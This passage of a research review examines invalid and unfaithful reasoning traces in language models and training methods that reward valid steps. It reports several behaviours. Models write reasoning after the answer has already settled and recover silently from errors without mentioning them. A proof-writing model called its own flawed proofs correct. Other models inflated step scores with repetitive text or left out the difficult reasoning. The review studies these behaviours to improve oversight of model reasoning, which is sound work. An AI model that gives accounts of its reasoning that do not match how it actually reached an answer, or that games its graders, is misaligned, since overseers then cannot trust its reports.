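The program checks that the trace defines every symbol before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities it should, that the arithmetic is right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. A trace with 21 × 16 = 15 would fail on arithmetic. A trace with m = A + w would also fail, even though A and Q are both 21, because the fourth step should use Q.

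The team trained small models from scratch on correct traces for problems that need up to 15 operations, then tested them on harder ones. Each row of the table covers 4,096 problems, and the last column shows the process error rate.

| Operations needed | Right answers | Of these, with an invalid trace | Process error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
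| 21 | 3,185 | 397 | 12.5% |
| 22 | 2,776 | 595 | 21.4% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems, 384 (51%) passed every check on form and arithmetic. A reader can find their faults, usually a step that uses the wrong quantity, only by comparing the trace with the problem.

The answers stayed right for mundane reasons. In 234 traces, the step with the wrong input still had the right value, often because two quantities happened to be equal. In 119, multiplying by zero removed the effect of a wrong value. In 20, the model used a wrong value to calculate the answer, but the error didn't change the result. In one of these, Z is 5 more than X, and the answer is 9 times the difference between them. The model calculated X as 15 instead of 6, but the difference is 5 whatever X is.

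The checker is stricter than a mathematician would be. The manatee problem states that Q equals A, so using A in the fourth step is legitimate, and some of the 234 traces may contain similar harmless substitutions. Another 352 traces failed because the program could not parse them, in one case because the model wrote a capital U for a lower-case u. A step demonstrably introduced a wrong value in 143 traces, or 6% of the right answers, and the unparsed traces may contain more such errors. The 31.6% figure correctly measures how many traces break the rules of iGSM, but it overstates how often a human grader would find false mathematics.

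### Training on damaged traces

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on traces they had deliberately spoiled, each with the correct final answer attached. This tests what a trace must contain to be useful. The table gives the share of right answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
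| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| Swapped with another problem's | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A model trained on swapped traces writes steps unrelated to its problem. When asked about the bones of a shark, it defined three quantities involving canned peas and canned broth, all equal to 0, then gave the correct answer, 11. Its accuracy was 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% scored by the model trained without traces. Both could solve short problems without writing relevant steps, and the irrelevant steps didn't help. On problems beyond the training range, the model with swapped traces scored about 17%, little better than the 15% it would have scored by always answering zero.

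Shuffling gave a different result. The team mixed the tokens (words and pieces of words) in the opening sentences of each trace into one unreadable block and left the rest alone. Because the team rounded up to whole sentences, the 10% setting scrambled about 21% of the tokens. A model trained on these traces did as well as the one trained on correct traces. Its 2-point lead on the hardest problems does not show that it was better, since two models trained on correct traces in the same way differed by about 10 points. None of its traces passed the check, but no trace with a scrambled opening could pass, and the later sentences were well formed.

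In the 30% setting, the model answered 75% of problems with exactly 15 operations correctly, compared with 25% for the model without traces. It depended heavily on writing a trace, even though none of its traces was a valid derivation. An invalid trace can therefore be essential to a right answer, so a judge should not assume that a bad argument played no part in reaching it.

Some features of a trace also come from training and reveal little about how the model approached the problem. Models trained on correct traces almost never calculate a quantity they don't need, and iGSM's designers took this as evidence of planning. But the training questions always asked for the last quantity in the chain. When the question asked for a different quantity, the share of right answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% on problems generated with 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% on versions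 with more irrelevant facts. For example, a model asked only about the manatee's salivary glands tends to go on to calculate the organs too.

### How much very small models can show

The models in the iGSM study have 124 million parameters. The main model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 was about 1,400 times larger. The iGSM models learned one kind of problem in one rigid format, and nobody trained them to express doubt about their work or revise it. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly to leading models. The 31.6% rate can't be used to estimate how often a 2026 model would write an invalid proof.

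The study is better evidence that invalid traces can arise without outcome rewards. The team trained these models to imitate correct traces and used no rewards, and the models had no reason to hide their reasoning. Even so, validity fell faster than accuracy as the problems got harder. In ProcessBench, the process error rate also rises with difficulty among much larger models.

The authors caution that useful reasoning may lie behind an invalid trace, and the shark problem illustrates this. The model must have got 11 from the question somehow, but the trace contains no hint of how. The authors did not test whether any trace was faithful.

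### Steps written after the answer has settled

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when larger models settle on an answer, using nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of problems. At each step, they converted the model's internal activity into the probability it would give the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 0.3. They also checked whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, and on 53% to 74% of steps in MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

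In the most common kind of disagreement (58%), the internal measure hardly moved during the step. Li and colleagues call these steps confabulated and interpret them as text that the model writes after it has settled on an answer. But 85% of them occurred without premature convergence, the team's term for the internal measure settling at least two steps before the answer appears. Most were therefore probably not written long after the model had decided. Garcia, using different probes, found that models settled on their answers early less than 5% of the time.

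To test whether these steps mattered, Li and colleagues cut traces short at a confabulated step and asked the model for the answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut the same trace at a random step. That comparison overstates the support for the theory, because they chose the confabulated step at which the model's internal probability of the right answer was highest. In a fairer comparison, with a cut one or two steps away, the advantage was 2.8 points.

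On MATH-500, the test set closest to competition mathematics, cutting at a confabulated step made a difference of −0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. There was therefore no sign that these steps were more dispensable than their neighbours. The effects were clearest on simpler tasks, such as working out the order of a few objects.

The team also kept each trace whole and replaced one step with text from a different problem. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance, while replacing a neighbouring or random step lowered it by about 2 points. This supports the claim that models make little use of confabulated steps. It also shows that any single step mattered little, since replacing a random one with unrelated text left nearly all the answers intact.

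The measure of unexplained dependence in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* is harder to apply to invalid steps. In the manatee trace, the last step uses A and m, so the measure would detect whether w also helped predict that step. But the measure assumes that each step can be derived from some set of earlier steps, and an invalid step can't be.

### Starting a model from a flawed step

In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model recovered from a flawed first step. They had GPT-4o-mini write one such step for each of 100 problems from MATH-500, then made Qwen3-4B continue as if the step were its own. In one example, the step gives each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, inverting the fraction in the correct formula, 180(n − 2)/n. For the seven-sided polygon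 in the problem, this gives 252 degrees, which is impossible for a regular polygon, so a model could have caught the error by checking the result.

Qwen3-4B usually did not recover from a flawed start. It answered 20% of the problems correctly before further training and 19% after training with an ordinary outcome reward, although the trained version solved 41% when it started from scratch. Training that included flawed starts raised recovery to 24% and left accuracy from scratch at 41%. With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the improvement from 19% to 24% may be chance, but the low rate of recovery is much more certain.

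Models trained to reason at length did far better. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open reasoning models on 600 olympiad problems. They altered each model's own reasoning trace at one of five points, let the model continue eight times, and counted a recovery if at least five of the eight answers were right. Most models nearly always recovered from wrong steps and false facts. The two strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps in a row.

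One problem asks for a two-digit number N such that putting a 5 in front gives 12 less than nine times N. Since 500 + N = 9N − 12, the answer is 64. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9, the model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Expressions of doubt became more common after most alterations. But rewording the whole trace halved the share of sentences expressing doubt, from about 15% to 7% or 8%, and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other alteration. Rewording may have lowered accuracy by removing the model's self-checking. A drop after rewording therefore doesn't prove that the wording contained hidden information, though the 2023 test might suggest it does.

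The choice of problems explains part of the gap between these two studies. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so a model that abandoned its trace could start again and succeed. Qwen3-4B's problems were not selected this way, and it had little room to write. An experiment in which models continued from each other's traces also suggests that a model's ability matters more than the state of the trace. A model with 1.5 billion parameters recovered on 65% of its own altered traces and 67% of QwQ-32B's, while the much larger QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of the smaller model's traces.

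### Why recovery weakens the evidence

When a model reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its steps, the recovery is puzzling only if the model never mentions the mistake. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, changed a number that the answer depended on in solutions to arithmetic word problems. They then sorted the recoveries by hand according to whether the model mentioned the mistake, and found both kinds in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B.

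GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 all recovered more often when the number was wrong by 101 than when it was wrong by 1. For GPT-4, the larger error produced more open recoveries and fewer silent ones. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, it mostly produced more silent ones. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier, in the question or the reasoning, and least often when the wrong number appeared twice. Yee and colleagues call silent recoveries unfaithful. The written argument is invalid, but the model may have taken the correct number from earlier in the text, so it need not have known the answer in advance.

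When a model reaches the right answer despite an uncorrected error, it may have already had the answer, or it may have been working it out and got past the error without writing a correction. A model that already has the answer will nearly always give it. If a model that is working it out gets past such errors in a fraction r of cases, seeing the right answer multiplies the odds that the model already had it by about 1/r. The odds rise fivefold when r is 20%, but only by about a tenth when r is 90%, so in that case a judge learns almost nothing.

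For silent recoveries in current models, r is uncertain because the published rates for reasoning models also count open recoveries. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier for a model to notice than its own, which can come from a mistaken belief that it applies again when checking. For both reasons, r is probably lower than the near-perfect published rates, which makes an uncorrected error somewhat stronger evidence. But r should rise as models improve, so the same error is weaker evidence about a strong model than about a weak one.

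A change with a predictable result is more informative than a random one. In the manatee trace, someone could change the second step to A = 20. A model that follows the change will get Q = 20 and m = 15, and answer 1. If it answers 14, it ignored or corrected the step. If it answers anything else, the change may only have disrupted its reasoning. The test also needs several runs with the original trace, because a model's answers vary even when the steps are unchanged. A problem that begins "prove that" already gives the conclusion, so the experimenter has to look for changes in the later steps instead.

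## Rewarding valid steps in training

Altering the steps of a finished solution can show whether a model used them, but not why it learned to write invalid ones. A likely reason is that developers often reward reasoning models in training only for correct final answers. Several teams have tried rewarding the reasoning as well.

### How an outcome reward treats an invalid step

In this kind of training, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, a program compares each final answer with the key, and an update makes the successful solutions more likely. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each solution with the rest of its group. The solution's advantage is

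A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A positive advantage makes every word of the solution more likely, and a negative one makes every word less likely.

Suppose four of the eight solutions in a group have the right answer, and two of those four contain an invalid step. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each solution with a right answer gets an advantage of +1 and each of the others gets −1. Training reinforces the two flawed solutions as strongly as the two sound ones, and the invalid steps as strongly as the steps around them. A careful derivation that reaches a wrong answer because of a slip in its last line gets −1.

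### Why outcome rewards may still favour valid reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training still favours valid reasoning on average if valid traces reach the right answer more often than invalid ones. Let p be the share of traces that are valid, and let a and b be the success rates of valid and invalid traces. Before division by σ, the average advantage is (1 − p)(a − b) for valid traces and −p(a − b) for invalid ones.

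For example, suppose 40% of a model's traces are valid, and that valid traces succeed 90% of the time and invalid ones 30%. The mean reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54. Valid traces get an average push of 0.9 − 0.54 = +0.36, and invalid traces get 0.3 − 0.54 = −0.24. Dividing by σ, which is about 0.5 here, roughly doubles both.

This is compatible with the group of eight. An invalid trace that reaches the right answer gets +0.46, the same as a valid trace that does. But 70% of invalid traces reach a wrong answer and get −0.54, which outweighs the reinforcement of those that reach the right one.

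The push depends on the gap between a and b. If the model can recall the answer, invalid traces may succeed as often as valid ones, 90% of the time, and both pushes are then zero. If an easy guess lets invalid traces succeed 85% of the time, the pushes shrink to +0.03 and −0.02. If invalid traces succeed more often than valid ones, training favours them. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that biases from a model's earlier training can produce right answers by coincidence, and that outcome rewards may then reinforce bad reasoning.

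Training can also reward a successful but invalid heuristic even when it penalizes invalid traces on average. In the example, suppose 15% of all traces use an unproved assumption that works 90% of the time, while the remaining invalid traces, 45% of the total, succeed 10% of the time. Invalid traces still succeed 30% of the time overall and get −0.24 on average, but those that use the assumption get +0.36, the same as valid reasoning. The algebra applies to any trait correlated with right answers, and Wen and colleagues use it to explain why models trained this way write longer traces.

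### Counting only sound solutions

Researchers often measure Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K solutions has the right answer. Training with outcome rewards raises Pass@1, but the untrained model often catches up when K is large. Some researchers conclude that training only helps a model find answers it could already reach in fewer attempts. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's right answers came from flawed reasoning, so they defined CoT-Pass@K, which counts a solution only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct.

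The group of eight contains 28 pairs of solutions, and 22 of them include a right answer, so Pass@2 is 79%. Only 13 pairs include a sound solution with a right answer, so CoT-Pass@2 is 46%.

Wen and colleagues compared the open model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up on Pass@K, but the trained version stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. The difference was less apparent on the easier problems of MATH-500 and the AMC. Training with outcome rewards did not improve results on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

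These results depend on a model grader with 8 billion parameters, and its mistakes matter more as K grows. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,024 solutions have right answers but flawed reasoning, and the grader wrongly passes 1% of such solutions. If its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of passing at least one, which is enough for the problem to count as solved. Such errors would mostly help the untrained model, so they probably don't explain the gap. But the grader could produce the gap by wrongly rejecting the untrained model's sound solutions. To limit that risk, Wen and colleagues ran the grader on each solution several times, compared strict and lenient voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand.

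The team also repeated the training and graded solutions along the way. The share of right answers with valid reasoning rose steadily from the start. After 180 training steps, nearly every answer to the easier training problems was right, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still contained flawed reasoning. The formula predicts this, because once invalid traces nearly always reach the right answer, they earn almost the same reward as valid ones.

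Two other teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards and got conflicting results. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the process error rate stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate fell from 26% before training to 8% afterwards. *FAPO* used the open model Qwen3-32B as its grader, while *Beyond Correctness* used Claude, and the problems also differed, so comparing the results may tell us little about the training itself. Reasoning can also improve while the rate stays constant. If accuracy doubles from 30% to 60% and 30% of correct solutions are still flawed, the share of all solutions that are both right and sound doubles from 21% to 42%, and the share that are right but flawed doubles from 9% to 18%.

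### Whether the model comes to rely on its reasoning

A model may also learn to answer without using its trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues examined this possibility with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

- Causal importance: Cut the trace at each point in turn and see how likely the model is to give its final answer from there. The score averages the differences between these probabilities and the one after the full trace. It is near zero if the model was already as likely to give that answer before it wrote anything.
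- Sufficiency: Remove the answer from the trace and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work out the answer from what is left, once with the question and once without it. A trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer, and 0 otherwise.

Neither measure tests validity. Someone who reads "strike out the 6s in 16/64" will get 1/4 with or without the question, so an invalid method can have perfect sufficiency.

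Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of computer-generated puzzle, such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 kinds, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. Sufficiency fell on 17. In a similar experiment with Llama 3.2-3B, the trained model's entire trace on one type of number puzzle was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

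The team then trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer directly, with no trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than this direct-answer model. It was 18 points more accurate on tasks where either measure had ended high. The low scores therefore identified traces that the model did not need.

On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, outcome rewards by contrast raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues suggest that success on such problems requires better intermediate reasoning, whereas a model can learn many of the puzzles without it. This fits Wen and colleagues' argument, since outcome rewards can favour good reasoning only where it improves the chance of a right answer.

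Two changes to training helped on the puzzles. The first was to train the model to imitate traces by o3-mini before using outcome rewards, which the team tried on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. With 512 example traces, sufficiency ended at about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 with none. The second was to add either measure to the outcome reward, which generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

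### Rewards for the reasoning

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem to catch the kinds of flaw the team had identified, such as miracle steps. The team then trained a small grader to apply these schemes and score each solution from 0 to 10. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with this score and another with an ordinary outcome reward.

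Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 solutions has both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts, so it doesn't show how often a single solution is sound. On the 2024 AIME, it was 26.7% for the model trained on outcomes and 62.6% for the one trained on marking schemes. The ordinary pass rate was 31.2 points higher than this for the first model and 21.3 points higher for the second. If those gaps are also for 1,024 attempts, the first model reached the right answer on about 58% of the problems, but on more than half of those it never produced reasoning that Gemini accepted. The second model reached the right answer on about 84%, and never produced accepted reasoning on about a quarter of those.

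The remaining errors were also of different kinds.

| Flaw in solutions with right answers | Outcome reward | Marking-scheme reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 | −71% |
| Operation applied without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 | −51% |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 | −22% |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 67 | 118 | +76% |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer solutions, which leave more room for mistakes. If a solution replaces a miracle step with a complete derivation but has one stray arithmetic error, it is still flawed, though a reader can follow and repair it.

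Gemini judged these comparisons, and it also produced the marking schemes and the scores used to train the grader. The second model may therefore have learned to write solutions that Gemini in particular rates highly. The team compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no bias towards the second model. However, 17.6% of the solutions that the small grader gave full marks were flawed, so training still rewarded some bad reasoning.

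Ding and colleagues kept the outcome reward but reduced it for right answers whose solutions contain an invalid step. A sound solution scores 1, a flawed solution with a right answer scores 0, and any solution with a wrong answer scores −1. The table shows the scores for the group of eight under this rule, the ordinary reward, and a harsher rule that treats flawed solutions as wrong.

| Advantage under each rule | Right and sound (2) | Right but flawed (2) | Wrong (4) |
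|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Reduced reward for flawed solutions | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Flawed solutions count as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Under the reduced reward, training still slightly encourages flawed solutions because they score above the group's average. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong ones, the average rises above zero and training starts to discourage flawed ones. Ding and colleagues wanted this switch because flawed solutions seemed to help early in training, when the model could rarely produce a sound one. Counting flawed solutions as wrong from the start gave better final results but slowed early progress. With the reduced reward, the process error rate fell and AIME scores improved.

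The team also tried a reward based on the proportion of steps that were correct before the first error the grader detected, but it backfired. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Its solutions then had gaps where the difficult reasoning should have been, and such gaps are themselves invalid steps.

Ye and colleagues had similar trouble when they added a step-scoring model's average score to the outcome reward. The trained model's solutions became longer and more repetitive, which raised the average score, but its accuracy over five test sets was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% for the outcome reward alone. They had more success using the step scores to choose which solutions to train on. For each problem, they generated extra solutions, kept the correct ones with the highest step scores and the incorrect ones with the lowest, and trained on these with the outcome reward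 alone. This raised average accuracy to 51.7%.

One of their examples asks for the fewest weighings on a balance that will find a counterfeit among coins weighing 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, when the counterfeit may be too heavy or too light. A model correctly answered two, but its plan began by weighing the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 and 5 gram coins, which wouldn't balance even if all four were genuine. A valid plan is to weigh the 2 and 3 gram coins against the 5 gram coin, then the 1 and 2 gram coins against the 3 gram coin. If only the first weighing balances, the 1 gram coin is counterfeit, and if only the second does, the 5 gram coin is. If neither balances, the counterfeit is the 2 gram coin if its side rises both times or falls both times, and the 3 gram coin otherwise. One weighing isn't enough because it has only three possible results and any of the four coins could be counterfeit.

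Ye and colleagues report that the filter removed 66% of the right answers with flawed reasoning. Random selection would have removed 50%, because the filter discarded half of all right answers. By these figures, filtering lowers the process error rate among the solutions used for training from 26% to about 18%. After training, the process error rate on test problems was 6% with the filter and 8% without it.

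*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that small models trained only on step rewards scored 0.64 on CoT-Pass@1, up from 0.33 before training. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain an outcome reward would have produced. The reward that produced the most valid traces weighted the steps at 90% and the answer at 10%.

### Rewards for whole proofs

An outcome reward doesn't work on a problem that begins "prove that", so developers who want models to write proofs have to reward the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on proofs that experts had scored 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. A grader rewarded only for matching these scores could correctly give a bad proof a 0 but invent the flaws. The team therefore trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed, and made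 the grader's reward depend on that check too. The checking model's average score for the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

Shao and colleagues had noticed that their proof-writing model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the grader easily found flaws. They made it follow each proof with an assessment of that proof, and set the reward at

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the assessment).

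A model that writes a worthless proof and accurately explains what is wrong with it earns a reward of up to 0.24, but nothing if it gives the proof full marks. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. Unlike an outcome reward, this gives the model a direct incentive to admit an invalid step.

The finished system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked the proofs. These results are not due to the reward alone, because the model also searched extensively, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and revising the best ones for up to 16 rounds.

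In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) applied whole-proof rewards to a model with only 4 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. For the reward stage, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 7-point marking schemes for about 5,000 olympiad problems, and the open model gpt-oss-20B used them to mark the proofs.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench (final answers only) |
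|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After imitation | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| After whole-proof rewards | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |

Imitation produced nearly all the gain on IMO-ProofBench, while the rewards added another 12 points on ProofBench. The rewards also raised final-answer scores by 10 points, although training included no problems that asked only for an answer.

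A member of the team checked a sample of proofs against their automatic marks and found no clear sign that the model had learned to exploit its grader. The starting model's proofs often contained circular reasoning and unjustified simplifications, which the team member attributed to its earlier training, which rewarded final answers. This is an informed opinion, because the team did not train a matching model without outcome rewards. Earlier work on computer-generated word problems also found that models trained only on correct traces can write invalid steps.

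Formal proofs avoid the problem of graders that can be fooled into accepting invalid steps. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the proof checker Lean supplies one reward for the whole proof and another for each tactic (a single command in the proof). The method works only for proofs written in Lean.

### Valid or faithful

A grader that reads only the solution can reward valid steps, but it can't check how the model got the answer. Training with this reward may therefore teach a model to write a valid argument for an answer it recalled. This helps someone who needs a proof, but it also removes the invalid step that might have made a reader suspect that the model hadn't derived the answer.

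Mang and colleagues' 71% reduction in miracle steps may mean that the model stopped relying on recalled answers, or that it learned to write derivations leading up to them. Repeating their answer-only test on both trained models would help show which. If the model trained on marking schemes still had the right answer among its 64 candidates just as often, the training probably changed its writing more than its ability to recall answers.

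The assessments in DeepSeekMath-V2 come closer to rewarding honesty, but they cover only the quality of the proof. A model's assessment can accurately describe its proof as complete without mentioning that the model had the answer beforehand.

Some newer methods aim to improve faithfulness itself. *Drop the Act* (2026) uses a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, to detect text written after the model has committed to an answer, and filters training rewards based on the results. Such text fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas. *Drop the Act* notes that a correct step can still come after the commitment, so this method and step scoring address different faults. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) keeps the rewards unchanged but alters how training updates the model, so that the model's behaviour depends more on what it has written. Yu and colleagues' reward for causal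 importance has a similar aim.

These methods need care when the task is to write a proof. Someone who guesses that the answer to a problem is "all even k" still has to prove it, so the proof comes after they have committed to an answer. A reward that discouraged text written after that point could discourage the proof itself.
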